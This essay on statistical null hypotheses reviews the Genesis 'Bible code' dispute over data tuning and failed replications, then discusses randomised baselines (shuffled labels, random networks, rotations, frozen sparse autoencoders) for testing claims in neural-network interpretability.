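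Witztum's better argument, which doesn't depend on the rules, is that arbitrary choices do no harm if the person making them doesn't know which names will succeed. He is right, and Havlin could have chosen every spelling by tossing a coin without biasing the test. Witztum says that Havlin didn't know which names did well or how the experiment would measure success.

Witztum argues that someone rigging the list would not have left out names that strengthened the result. He cites names that Havlin later admitted omitting by mistake or for reasons he could no longer remember. Ten of them were the right length for the experiment. Three of those have no ELS in Genesis, and adding the other seven would have made P2 twenty times smaller.

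The factor of twenty is less impressive than it looks, because P2 is a poor measure of success. In *The Choice of Date Forms*, McKay describes giving every rabbi on the first list an extra "date" made of six letters picked at random from Genesis, which should have added only noise. Yet P1 improved more than 30% of the time, and about 1% of the time it improved by a factor of 1,000. P2 behaved similarly.

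The permutation rank is a better guide. With the seven names added, Witztum found that the true pairing ranked 18th out of 100 million on P4. The critics' estimate for the original list works out at about 68th, so including the missing names would have improved the rank almost fourfold. This is evidence that nobody tuned the list to get the strongest possible result. It is weaker evidence against partial tuning, which McKay argues for in *Codes in War and Peace*. He argues that some inconsistencies in the list helped the result, some made no difference and some hurt it, but the overall bias was towards success.

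The critics replied mainly that Havlin had written the rules down too late and that the list applied them unevenly. He wrote most of them down only in 1996, nine or ten years after the lists, in answer to the critics' questions. By then it was hard to tell whether the rules had produced the choices or merely described them. The list used three forms of Rabbi Moshe Zacut's surname, "Zacut", "Zacuto" and "Zacuta", which helped the result a great deal, but only one form of Rabbi Benbenest's, although Havlin's own articles contain a variant.

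The critics also revised their list in 1999 to meet some of Witztum's objections. They said that the new version was more accurate and closer to the original, and that it did even better in *War and Peace*.

Witztum and Havlin disagree about what each of them did. In June 1997, Havlin wrote that checking the encyclopedia's data, including the dates, "was done only by me". Witztum says that he checked the dates himself and that Havlin supplied only names. The disagreement may only reflect faulty memory after a decade, but Witztum's claim that the choices were blind rests largely on these recollections.

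Readers who don't know Hebrew can't easily judge which list breaks more rules. But the critics only have to show that the rules left many choices open, even if their own list has flaws. Havlin's account of using discretion supports them on this.

### Eight ways to write a date

The choice of date forms is easier to trace, because there were only a few options. A Hebrew date consists of a day and a month, and prefixes meaning "on" or "in" and "of" can join them in various ways. The 1994 experiment used three of at least eight possible forms. The table gives the smallest of the four permutation ranks when each form is used alone, and McKay's count of how often six of the forms occur in the Responsa database.

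| Form (rough English equivalent) | In the experiment? | Uses in database | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | yes | 7,765 | 0.17 | 0.000017 |
| on 1 May | yes | 481 | 0.000008 | 0.0088 |
| 1 in May | yes | 2,771 | 0.0061 | 0.0088 |
| on 1 in May | no | 1,296 | 0.068 | 0.43 |
| 1 of May (prefix) | no | 308 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| on 1 of May (prefix) | no | 71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 1 of May (separate word) | no | – | 0.71 | 0.046 |
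| on 1 of May (separate word) | no | – | 0.47 | 0.14 |

Each of the three forms used in the experiment does well in at least one list, and the other five fail in both. (The 0.046 is the best of four ranks, so it isn't significant after the Bonferroni correction.) The eight forms allow 255 combinations, and the combination that Witztum and his colleagues used gives the best result for the second list on the published measure.

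Witztum says he and his colleagues used the most common forms. That is a reasonable explanation for omitting the "of" prefix, which appears in only 3% of the dates McKay counted. But "on 1 in May" fails and "on 1 May" succeeds, even though the first is more than twice as common.

The first list had already fixed the date forms, so nobody could have picked them to suit the second list. McKay suggests that the appellations were instead chosen to suit the date forms. If someone picks appellations because they lie close to dates in three particular forms, those forms will look like an inspired choice. McKay and colleagues call this indirect tuning, as distinct from direct tuning, which would mean trying several date forms and keeping the best.

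The table also shows that the first list's success comes mostly from the form "on 1 May" and the second's mostly from "1 May", which fails in the first list. If the second list had confirmed a real effect found in the first, we might expect the same forms to do well in both.

### Changing one choice at a time

McKay and colleagues extended this approach to the rest of the experiment in what they call the study of variations. They changed one seemingly arbitrary choice at a time, kept everything else the same, and recorded whether the result got weaker or stronger. If Witztum and his colleagues had made their choices blindly, about half of the alternatives should have produced a stronger result.

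As a simple example, two yes-or-no choices give four versions of an experiment. Assume that if changing each choice alone makes the result worse, changing both does too. Then the best version has two worse neighbours (versions that differ from it in one choice), the worst version has none, and the other two have one each. A version picked at random therefore has 0, 1 or 2 worse neighbours with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same as for the number of heads in two coin tosses.

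Under the same assumption, the number of worse neighbours for n choices follows the binomial distribution for n tosses of a fair coin. For twenty choices the average is ten, and twenty blind choices would have eighteen or more worse neighbours only about once in 5,000 times.

McKay and colleagues did not calculate such a figure for the real experiment. Many of its settings could take more than two values, some combinations made no sense, and nobody knew how well the assumption held. They call their evidence circumstantial and leave readers to judge its strength.

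Most of the changes weakened the result. The critics tried 67 alternatives to the formula for the distance between two ELSs, and none improved the permutation rank of either list. Writing the month of Cheshvan in its full form, Marcheshvan, made the second list's rank 51 times worse.

The limit on skips, which allows about 10 ELSs of each word, is perhaps the most telling case. Witztum and his colleagues said they used a limit only to save computing time. Changing the 10 to 5 weakens the second list's rank by a factor of about 20, while 15 weakens it by a factor of 2 and 20 by a factor of 7. Witztum objected that the critics had tested only round numbers and that some values in between give better results. McKay, in *The Analysis of Variations*, concedes that 10 isn't the very best value but says the overall curve is lowest near there.

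Some changes would have improved the result. For example, taking five row lengths from each skip instead of ten would have made the second list's rank five times better. Gans noticed that P1 for the first list would have been 7,000 times stronger if it had counted scores up to 0.5 instead of 0.2, and asked why anyone tuning the experiment would have missed this. That change improves the permutation test result by a factor of only about 2.5, but the permutation test didn't exist when the first list appeared, and an experimenter tuning P1 directly would have had good reason to make the change.

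Regression to the mean could also explain the pattern. A student who comes top in one exam will usually do a little worse in the next, because coming top took some luck as well as ability. Similarly, an extreme result that is partly luck will tend to weaken when someone changes the experiment slightly, even if nobody tuned the original experiment.

McKay and colleagues agree, but point out that this doesn't help believers in the code, because the 1994 paper's main claim was that luck could not explain its result. If the low rank reflects something real in Genesis, there is no obvious reason why small changes to the method should weaken the result more often than they strengthen it. A believer could reply that the experimenters had developed their measure on early examples, so it suited the code and most changes made it less sensitive. That might be true of the distance formula, but it is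 an odd explanation for a limit that was there to save computing time.

Witztum tried the method on lists whose history the critics knew, counting the changes that weakened each result. He argued that the count failed to detect tuning in the *War and Peace* list, which the critics had openly tuned, and wrongly indicated tuning in a list that an independent historian had compiled for them. McKay replied that raw counts mean little, because the variations are related to one another and the number of values tried for each setting is arbitrary.

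The reply is correct, but it also weakens the critics' own case. McKay and colleagues had emphasised that "only a small fraction" of changes strengthened the result, which is also a count. McKay's argument from single settings is stronger. The limit of ten affects the *War and Peace* list, whose compilers never adjusted that limit, in almost the same way as it affects the published list. It doesn't affect the historian's list in this way. We would expect this pattern from indirect tuning, though this is only one setting.

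By 2002 McKay thought that selecting the data might not fully explain why changes to the method so consistently weakened the second list's result. The program that Witztum and his colleagues distributed doesn't reproduce the distances in their preprints, and the preprints define the measure differently from one another. So the measure was not quite as fixed as Gans supposed, and it may have been tuned directly to some extent. McKay says it is "impossible to determine" how much such tuning contributed to the result.

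Kass, who had published the 1994 paper as a puzzle, found the critics' explanations "very convincing". He wrote that the weaker results from minor variations gave "good reason to think" that the choice of words had in effect tuned the method to the data.

### Two lists with nearly the same score

In the 1987 preprint, P2 was 1.29 × 10⁻⁹ for the first list and 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ for the second, so the first was only 1.12 times the second. To see how unusual this was, the critics pooled the 66 rabbis and repeatedly split them at random into groups of 34 and 32. The larger P2 was typically about 700 times the smaller. Fewer than one split in a hundred gave a ratio as low as 1.12.

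A real code wouldn't explain why the two lists gave such similar results, because two samples of a real effect should still differ by chance. Repeatedly adjusting the second list until its result matched the first's would explain it well. P2 would have been the natural number to aim for, since Witztum and his colleagues still believed it was a true probability. Psychologists have found that scientists expect a replication to resemble the original more closely than chance variation makes likely. An experimenter could therefore have kept adjusting the list until the numbers looked right, while thinking they were fixing mistakes.

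The critics calculated the probability of the coincidence only after noticing it. Two lists can look suspiciously alike in many ways, so the critics could have found one such likeness by chance. They acknowledged this and repeated the check on Gans's experiment with rabbis and cities. The two lists' permutation ranks were again unusually close, and fewer than 0.2% of random splits brought them as close. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but the second check was not fully independent because it used the same rabbis and appellations as the first.

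## What new trials of the Genesis claim found

The argument over Havlin's list depends on memories of the 1980s and fine points of Hebrew spelling. A more direct check is to have someone else compile the names and see whether they also lie close to the dates. McKay and colleagues arranged several such trials. They objected to the published scoring and shuffle but kept both because Witztum and his colleagues said this method detected the code.

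### A historian compiles the names

The critics recruited Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history at Tel Aviv University who had not seen the original lists, and asked him not to consult them. For the first trial, they told him which 32 rabbis were on the second list. He wrote down the appellations he thought correct, with no guidance on which kinds to include or how to spell them. He consulted another historian, David Assaf, and the two also corrected some of the encyclopedia's dates. The smallest of the four permutation ranks was 0.233, close to the average of 0.2 expected if there is no signal and the four statistics are independent.

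Emanuel then did the same for 26 previously untested rabbis, those with encyclopedia entries of one to one and a half columns. The smallest rank was 0.404.

The third trial addressed the possible objection that Emanuel's habits differed from Havlin's. Emanuel studied the first list's spelling rules and appellations, then tried to follow the same practices for the second list, which now had 33 rabbis because the critics had corrected mistakes in the original selection. This is about as close as anyone could come to repeating what Havlin is supposed to have done, and the smallest rank was 0.254.

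Unlike the first list, Emanuel's used articles sparingly and sometimes shortened "Rabbi" to one letter. The critics pointed this out to him, and he made some changes. The smallest rank then fell to 0.017, or 0.066 after the Bonferroni correction.

These fairly minor edits improved the result fifteenfold and brought it close to the usual 0.05 threshold. But this is weak evidence of a code. Diaconis's fairer scoring gave the edited list 0.647 with average scores and 0.743 with the smallest ones. The critics had also copied the published statistics and shuffle, which Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg chose when they already had the second list, so any bias in those choices would have helped the new list too.

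### Years, books and prime ministers

The 1994 experiment used only the day and month of each rabbi's birth or death. Bar-Natan, McKay and Alec Gindis tried the years instead, and then the titles of books the rabbis had written. They took the years and titles from two encyclopedias, using mechanical rules they had announced in advance. The critics also ran the original names and dates through the other four books of the Torah, which Jewish tradition does not rank below Genesis as a source of hidden messages.

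| Trial | Ranks calculated per list | Smallest, first list | Smallest, second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of birth and death | 6 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Book titles | 2 | 0.981 | 0.228 |
| Original data in Exodus | 4 | 0.0212 | 0.1010 |
| Original data in Leviticus | 4 | 0.6950 | 0.8467 |
| Original data in Numbers | 4 | 0.0046 | 0.6628 |
| Original data in Deuteronomy | 4 | 0.0664 | 0.7282 |

Allowing for the six attempts raises both results for years, which look borderline on their own, to about 0.3. For the first list's book titles, even the better of the two ranks was close to the worst possible.

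The result for the book of Numbers is harder to dismiss. Its 0.0046 becomes 0.018 after correction for four statistics, which would pass the usual threshold if it were the only test. Correcting for both lists and all four books raises it to about 0.15. Building on their criticism of the shuffle, McKay and colleagues caution that if the list of words favours the true pairing, a low rank in Genesis makes low ranks in other books more likely, with or without a code. That could explain why the first list also did fairly well in Exodus and Deuteronomy. The problem with the shuffle also means that the critics' own negative results come from an imperfect test.

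Rips had observed that the name of Theodor Herzl, a founder of Zionism, appears near Herzl's date of birth. This suggested a trial matching the names of Israel's presidents, prime ministers and parliamentary speakers with their dates of birth, first inauguration and death. James Price of Temple Baptist Seminary defined the data in advance, and the Academy for the Hebrew Language gave instructions for writing the dates. The ranks were 0.512 for P1 and 0.768 for P2. With only the day and month, written as in the 1994 experiment, they were 0.155 and 0.044. Even 0.044 isn't significant, because it is the best of four results.

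The critics also tested whether different appellations of the same rabbi lie near each other, as we might expect if the code brings related words together. They split each rabbi's appellations at random into two groups and measured the closeness between the groups. In ten splits, the smallest rank was 0.179 for the first list and 0.129 for the second.

### The seventy nations

Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg reported further successes in two unpublished papers from 1995 and 1996. The papers describe seven experiments, six of which gave positive results. The one that failed tested female names and copied the design of an experiment on male names. According to McKay and colleagues, it was the only one of the seven whose design left the experimenters no choices.

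The most impressive success was the experiment with biblical nations, which used the 70 descendants of Noah in chapter 10 of Genesis. It paired their names as they appear in the ordinary text with hidden phrases meaning "nation of", "country of", "language of" and "script of" each one, plus some less regular additions. The reported permutation ranks were between 4 and 17 in a billion. Rips recommended this experiment to Bar-Natan as involving no human input beyond the choice of topic.

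The experiment could have used other prefixes, however. When Bar-Natan and colleagues scored their 136 prefixes in Genesis, three of the experiment's four ranked first, second and third. The scores of the 132 unused prefixes, such as "king of" and "army of", were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. An experimenter who picked four prefixes at random from 100 equally plausible ones would include the top three about once in 40,000 tries. Bar-Natan and colleagues offer such figures only to give a sense of scale, because the real prefixes are not equally plausible. "Nation of", for example, is obviously a more natural choice than "sins of".

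Witztum and his colleagues said the four attributes came from the Vilna Gaon, an eighteenth-century rabbi who wrote that nations differ in name, country, dialect and script. But the experiment used a different word for dialect. The Gaon's word performs poorly, and so does "name of". The critics found four other attributes in the writings of Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi, and these gave a result in *War and Peace* about 100 times better than the original four gave in Genesis.

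### From dates to cities

Gans kept the 66 rabbis and their appellations but replaced the dates with the communities where the men were born or died. He got a permutation rank of roughly one in a million, which looked like independent support for the rabbis result. Zvi Inbal, a chemist who lectured on the codes, supplied the community names. In *The rise and fall of the Gans experiment*, McKay describes Inbal as a friend of Witztum and says that Gans received the rules for compiling the names only after running the experiment. Witztum maintains that the rules were a mechanical procedure for extracting names from reference works. Gans withdrew the paper for a time, then announced that he had rechecked the data and found an even stronger result.

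Researchers have many choices in how to spell place names in Hebrew. Szpiro (2006), in *Bible Codes*, gives the example of a German town that a Hebrew writer could render as Regensburg, Regenspurg or Regenspurk.

Barry Simon, a mathematician at Caltech and an Orthodox Jew, removed most of these decisions. He had assistants copy every city that an encyclopedia entry gave as a place of birth, death, residence, work or study, exactly as printed. The names from one encyclopedia produced smallest ranks of 0.133 and 0.324 for the two lists of rabbis, and those from another produced 0.324 and 0.052. A version closer to Gans's used only places of birth and death, and included two prefixes meaning "community of". It produced 0.550 and 0.117 for the two encyclopedias.

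Witztum later found mistakes in Simon's data. McKay accepts some of them but says that correcting them, or even making every change Witztum wanted, still produced no sign of a code.

### The committee at the Hebrew University

Critics had designed these trials, so believers had some reason to distrust them. A committee with members from both sides began work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1996, according to *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results* (Aumann and Furstenberg, 2004). *The Gans Report* (Bar-Natan, 2002) lists the five members as Bar-Natan, Rips, Aumann, Hillel Furstenberg and Isaak Lapides. Aumann chaired the committee at Rips's suggestion. Gindis, who opposed the codes, and Aish HaTorah, an organisation that promoted them, paid for the experts.

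*Analyses of the “Gans” Committee Report*, by Aumann, Furstenberg and colleagues, contains four separate and partly conflicting accounts of the committee's work. The committee began by examining Inbal's rules but moved on to two new experiments. Bar-Natan proposed a "fresh" one, which left the list of places to an outside expert. Rips proposed a "replicative" one that followed Gans more closely. Its experts first identified the places of birth and death, then the names of the communities and their spellings. Rips supplied spelling rules. Furstenberg, whom the other members considered the most objective, chose the experts and did not tell the rest of the committee who they were. The experts did not know how their data would be analysed.

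McKay calculated the results in July 2002, and Witztum confirmed them to within sampling error. Bar-Natan reports a permutation rank of 0.463 for the fresh experiment and 0.578 for the replicative one. McKay's history gives 0.617 for the replicative experiment. By either figure, more than half of the shuffled pairings in that experiment did as well as the true one.

Only Aumann and Furstenberg signed the final report in 2004. Bar-Natan and Rips had resigned, and Lapides refused to sign. Bar-Natan had already published the results as a "complete failure" of the codes, so three of the five members accepted the negative finding. Szpiro's remark that two members out of five are not a majority is true only of the signatures.

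### Were the data too poor?

Lapides objected that the experts' work contained dozens of errors. One expert supplied places for Rabbi Shalom Shabazi instead of Rabbi Shalom Sharabi, and in 14 cases the expert's stated sources did not match the data. The committee's representatives gave some instructions orally, added a group of experts not mentioned in the protocol, and could not remember exactly what they had asked that group to do. In the fresh experiment, the expert never supplied the prefixes or the separate list of Jewish communities that the instructions called for.

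Lapides took these errors largely from documents that Witztum had submitted, so the two dissents are not independent. Still, many of the errors were real, and the first expert admitted six. Witztum also says that he complained as soon as he saw the lists, before agreeing to do any calculations. That counts in his favor, because an objection is more credible when it comes before the result.

Furstenberg answered that some departures from the plan were unavoidable. For example, the second expert could often guess the rabbi from the dates supplied with a town, so the stages would no longer have been independent. Aumann argued that occasional mistakes by experts were part of the design, and did not see how the committee could have planned it better.

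McKay tested whether errors on this scale could hide an effect as strong as the one Gans reported. He scrambled the letters of some of Gans's place names and reran the experiment, ten times for each of several error rates. The ranks became as ordinary as the committee's only when the corruption far exceeded the actual differences between its data and Gans's. This answers the objection fairly well for an effect of that size, though not for a weaker one.

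McKay also compared the place names that only one side had used. Names found only in Gans's data had a permutation rank of 4 in a million. Names found only in Furstenberg's had a rank of 996,092 in a million, so nearly every shuffled pairing did better. A real code might leave wrong names with ordinary scores, but it would not explain why they scored so badly. This pattern would be expected if someone had rejected names because they scored badly. McKay devised the comparison after seeing the results and claims only "some support" from it.

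Witztum tried to salvage the fresh experiment by revising its list. He added three special community names and two prefixes meaning "community of", and respelled the place names by the rules Rips had written for the other experiment. The ranks were about 0.0006 and 0.0009 when he used only the prefixed names, and 0.006 and 0.005 when he also included the plain names.

This is the best result that the proponents got from the committee's data. The committee had adopted the prefixes and spelling rules in advance for the replicative experiment, so Witztum did not invent them for this analysis. But that experiment failed, and he chose which list to repair, and how, after both lists had failed. Applying the spelling rules also takes judgement about how people pronounced each name. A rank of 0.0006 could remain significant after a modest correction for these choices, but it is hundreds of times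 weaker than Gans's original result, and nobody has repeated it with new data.

### How strong should a code be?

Kass introduced the critics' article in 1999 and agreed that "the puzzle has been solved". He explained that none of the 1994 paper's reviewers had believed in the code, but nobody he asked would spend the time needed to reanalyse the data. He had published the paper in the hope that a reader would, and many people outside statistics mistook publication for scientific approval.

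Gans was not persuaded. In the *Primer*, he argued that when a result has odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, we must reject chance and accept that the codes exist. McKay replied that rejecting chance leaves every other explanation open. He pointed out that physicists expect odds of about 3 million to 1 before announcing a new particle, and that many even stronger results have been false alarms.

The 1994 paper never said how strong the code should be or which words it should contain. McKay and colleagues cite a critique by Hasofer that objects to this lack of an explicit alternative hypothesis. It makes failed replications hard to interpret, because what they tell us depends on the power of the test, the probability that it would detect the effect if the effect were real. After a test misses its significance threshold, the odds that the effect exists change as follows:

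new odds = old odds × (1 − power) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.05, a miss cuts the odds by about 90% if the power is 0.9, but by only about 5% if the power is 0.1.

The original result gives some idea of the new trials' power to detect a code. About 64 of its 163 scores were 0.2 or lower, compared with about 33 expected by chance. If a new list of the same size contained an equally strong code, but half of its words were wrong and scored no better than chance, we would expect about 48 low scores. That is three standard deviations above 33 if the scores were independent. They aren't, so the real margin is smaller, but a code as strong as the one claimed should have shown up in at least some of Emanuel's lists.

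A proponent can suppose that the code is weaker or patchier than this, but then it is harder to explain why both of the original lists, and Gans's cities, did so well. One suggestion is that the code was once stronger and centuries of copying damaged it. McKay and colleagues point out that a single added or lost letter breaks every ELS that spans it, so copying errors should have destroyed the longest ones first. But the first list's result depends on long ELSs. When the critics ignored every ELS spanning more than 2,000 letters, all four of the list's permutation ranks rose above 0.15.

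Furstenberg thought there was a more basic problem. Nobody can know which events a divine author would have chosen to encode, so the absence of any particular event doesn't refute the codes. He invited the proponents to design an experiment that could count against the codes as well as for them.

Aumann had once thought the case for the codes "ironclad". The critics convinced him that the data could have been manipulated, but not that they had been, and he found it hard to believe the accusations against people he knew. After the committee's work, he returned to his original view that the codes were improbable, and said that even someone who rejected the experiments because of their errors would reach that view. For someone who accepts the experiments, the formula implies a somewhat lower probability than they started with, at least for a code as strong as the one Gans reported.

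## What to randomise in a network, and what each choice tests

In the Genesis experiment, researchers could randomise either the pairing of rabbis with dates or the text itself. Researchers who study neural networks have many more options, because they can rerun the whole system with almost any part scrambled. A signal can easily stand out against one of the resulting null ensembles but not against another. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data, calls the choice of null "one of the most consequential decisions in this work".

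The table lists the main options for language models. An embedding is the vector a model looks up for each token before its first layer runs.

| What to randomise | What stays the same | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | The network, its activations and how often each label occurs | The match between activations and labels | Could luck explain the score? |
| All weights | The architecture, the inputs and sometimes the scale of the weights | Everything the network learned | Does the score depend on training? |
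| All weights except embeddings | The above, plus the learned vector for each token | What the layers learned | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Inputs (replaced by noise) | The trained weights | Any fixed link between a token and its vector | Does the score depend on the text? |
| Orientation of the activations (by rotation) | Distances and angles between activation vectors | Their position relative to particular neurons or fixed directions | Is this neuron or direction special? |
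| Later training (by using an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained network) | The architecture and whatever the network had learned by then | What it learned afterwards | When did the signal appear? |
| Part of the analysis tool (frozen at random values) | The trained network and its activations | Some of what the tool would have learned | Did the tool need to learn that part? |

Most of these randomisations take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that rotations and shuffled labels take no more compute than running the network once, and that none of the nulls it recommends requires training a new network.

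### Shuffled labels and probes that memorise

Shuffled labels test whether a probe's accuracy could be due to luck. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test whether the probe might be learning the task itself instead of relying on what the network had encoded. They gave every word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always belong to class 7. No network could have learned these labels in training, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may just be memorising words.

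*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports selectivity, but calculates it by subtracting the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels, which changes the test. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word keeps its label, so a probe that memorises the labels will also do well on new sentences that use the same words. Ordinary shuffled labels don't follow the words, so a probe trained on them will do about as badly as guessing on examples it hasn't seen, however much it can memorise.

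*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) seems to overlook a limit of label shuffling. The researchers ran 999 label shuffles for each probe and found an average AUROC of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.61 on held-out data. They argue that this rules out a probe flexible enough to fit anything. But a probe that flexible would also have scored about 0.50, and so would one that could work out the property from raw information in the activations, because shuffled labels leave no property to work out. The shuffles do rule out luck. The probes also could not have worked out very much, but the evidence for this is that they were linear, not how they scored on shuffled labels.

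Shuffling can also change more than the researcher intends. *What Would Falsify It?* studied how a cue pointing to one option affects a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Its shuffle relabelled the options separately for each question, which linked many more distinct pairs of options than the real data did. The shuffled options always formed a single connected network, while the real ones formed one to three separate networks. The paper reports this as an uncontrolled difference. It probably did no harm, because it gave the null more information, but it is the same kind of side effect as the unequal numbers of word pairs in the Genesis shuffle.

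### A hundred random networks

A probe can do better on real labels than on shuffled ones even when the network is untrained, so that result doesn't show that the network learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probe tests that address this problem, each with a null ensemble of 100 randomised networks.

The first was the sentiment test, in which every layer of BERT beat guessing but none stood out from the random copies. The design helps explain this, because the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text. Even a random network gives each token its own fixed vector, so the average still reflects, imperfectly, which words the text contains. A probe can learn that "awful" shifts the average one way and "wonderful" shifts it another, which is often enough to tell whether a film review is positive or negative.

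The result also doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The test used only 1,000 sentences, and BERT's advantage over the random copies rose clearly in the later layers, though it never became significant.

The second test used probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it comes from the words themselves. They are interested in how much the trained network adds to that.

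In the third test, probes on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone gave an R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe can predict, of about 0.45. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones at first, and about 25 standard deviations higher in the final layers.

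So this signal passed, but 25 standard deviations does not necessarily mean a big effect, because that number also depends on how much the random networks differ from one another. If they all score between 0.37 and 0.39, for example, even a modest improvement will be many standard deviations from their mean.

Because the test keeps the embeddings, it shows only that the layers add something to them. Most of the geography was already in the embeddings, and to find out whether training put it there, we'd need to randomise them as well. R² might not fall to zero even then, because place names contain regional fragments such as "San" and "burg", and a random network would still give each fragment its own vector.

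Random networks can do surprisingly well outside language too. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model of electrical recordings from the brain on a dataset called CHB-MIT. The pretrained model had an AUROC of 0.793, and three random versions averaged 0.691. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random networks achieved about two thirds of the pretrained model's gain over guessing. On another dataset, CAUEEG, the order was reversed. With three random networks, a rank test can't give a p-value below 1/4, so the evidence from CHB-MIT is the size of the gap and the closeness of the three random scores, which lay within 0.01 of each other.

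The same score can exceed one null and fall short of another. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared several measures of how similar two networks' internal features are. One of them, Bures similarity, was between 0.26 and 0.29 when the researchers paired one network's features for each image with the other network's features for a different image. It was 0.38 between a trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture. A similarity of 0.35 between two networks would therefore exceed the first null but not the second. These are single estimates without confidence intervals, but the gap between them is large.

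### What a rotation leaves alone

Rotating the activations means turning every activation vector in the same way, which preserves all the distances and angles between them. This sounds like a thorough scrambling, but for many claims it does nothing. A linear probe with weights w scores an activation vector x by the product w·x. If R is a rotation, then:

(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

A probe retrained on the rotated activations can therefore rotate its weights to match and get exactly the same accuracy as before. The null would score the same as the real data whatever the network had learned. The same is roughly true of a retrained SAE, since it can rotate its whole dictionary.

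A rotation is useful when the claim is about something that doesn't turn with the data, such as a particular neuron or a direction the researcher fixed in advance. Even then, the claim may be less interesting than it looks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from experiments on two small models, that networks with different random starting weights learn the same features in different orientations. If that holds for larger models, whether a feature lines up with neuron 512 depends mostly on the random starting weights.

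### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs are harder to test than probes because they have no labels to shuffle. Researchers have to judge the features instead, and because there are tens of thousands of them, they usually use another language model to do it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such automatic scores depend on the network having learned anything. (A transformer is the standard design for a language model.) They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

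- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding

For each SAE, they picked 100 features at random. A language model read the texts on which each feature was most active and wrote an explanation of what the feature responds to. The model then saw texts with certain tokens marked, and judged from the explanation whether the feature had responded to those tokens. The more accurate its judgements, the higher the explanation's AUROC.

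In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance, which shows that the scoring doesn't give high scores to just any explanation. A random network still gives "cat" the same embedding every time. An SAE feature can respond to that vector, so the explanation "the word cat" is correct and scores high. In the noise version, "cat" gets a new vector each time it appears, so there is no fixed vector for a feature to respond to.

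Heap and colleagues looked for this difference by measuring how widely each feature spreads its activity over different tokens. They used entropy, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens, where p is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on a given token. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we'd expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised models. So the trained and randomised networks differed in a way that the interpretability score didn't detect. Entropy isn't a measure of meaning either, since the noise version had high entropy in every layer.

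Why should an SAE find anything in a random network? Part of the answer is simple algebra. Suppose the input x is already a sum of a few features from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most of the numbers in z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

This is still a sum of the same few features, with new directions WD. Real layers also include steps other than multiplication. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a small random network with such steps seemed to make its inputs look even sparser, including inputs that were pure noise. They don't settle which of the two effects explains the results for Pythia.

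The tie is not universal, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse. The paper also cites earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. An early version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a criticism of SAEs. The evidence better supports the later version, which attributes the problem to the metrics in its title and says explicitly in the text that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

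### Dictionaries that barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network and stopped the SAE from learning properly.

The first test used SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs all did well at reproducing the data, capturing about 71% of its variance. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but another design, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200.

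Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so the researchers needed a null. An SAE's encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder stores each feature's direction and adds the active ones together. The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a third version, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

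The abstract reports that these baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", with 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing (predicting a concept from a single feature) and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing from the fully frozen decoder. The next table gives the results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12.

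| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within 0.80 of its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder within 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder within 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Decoder fully frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fully frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

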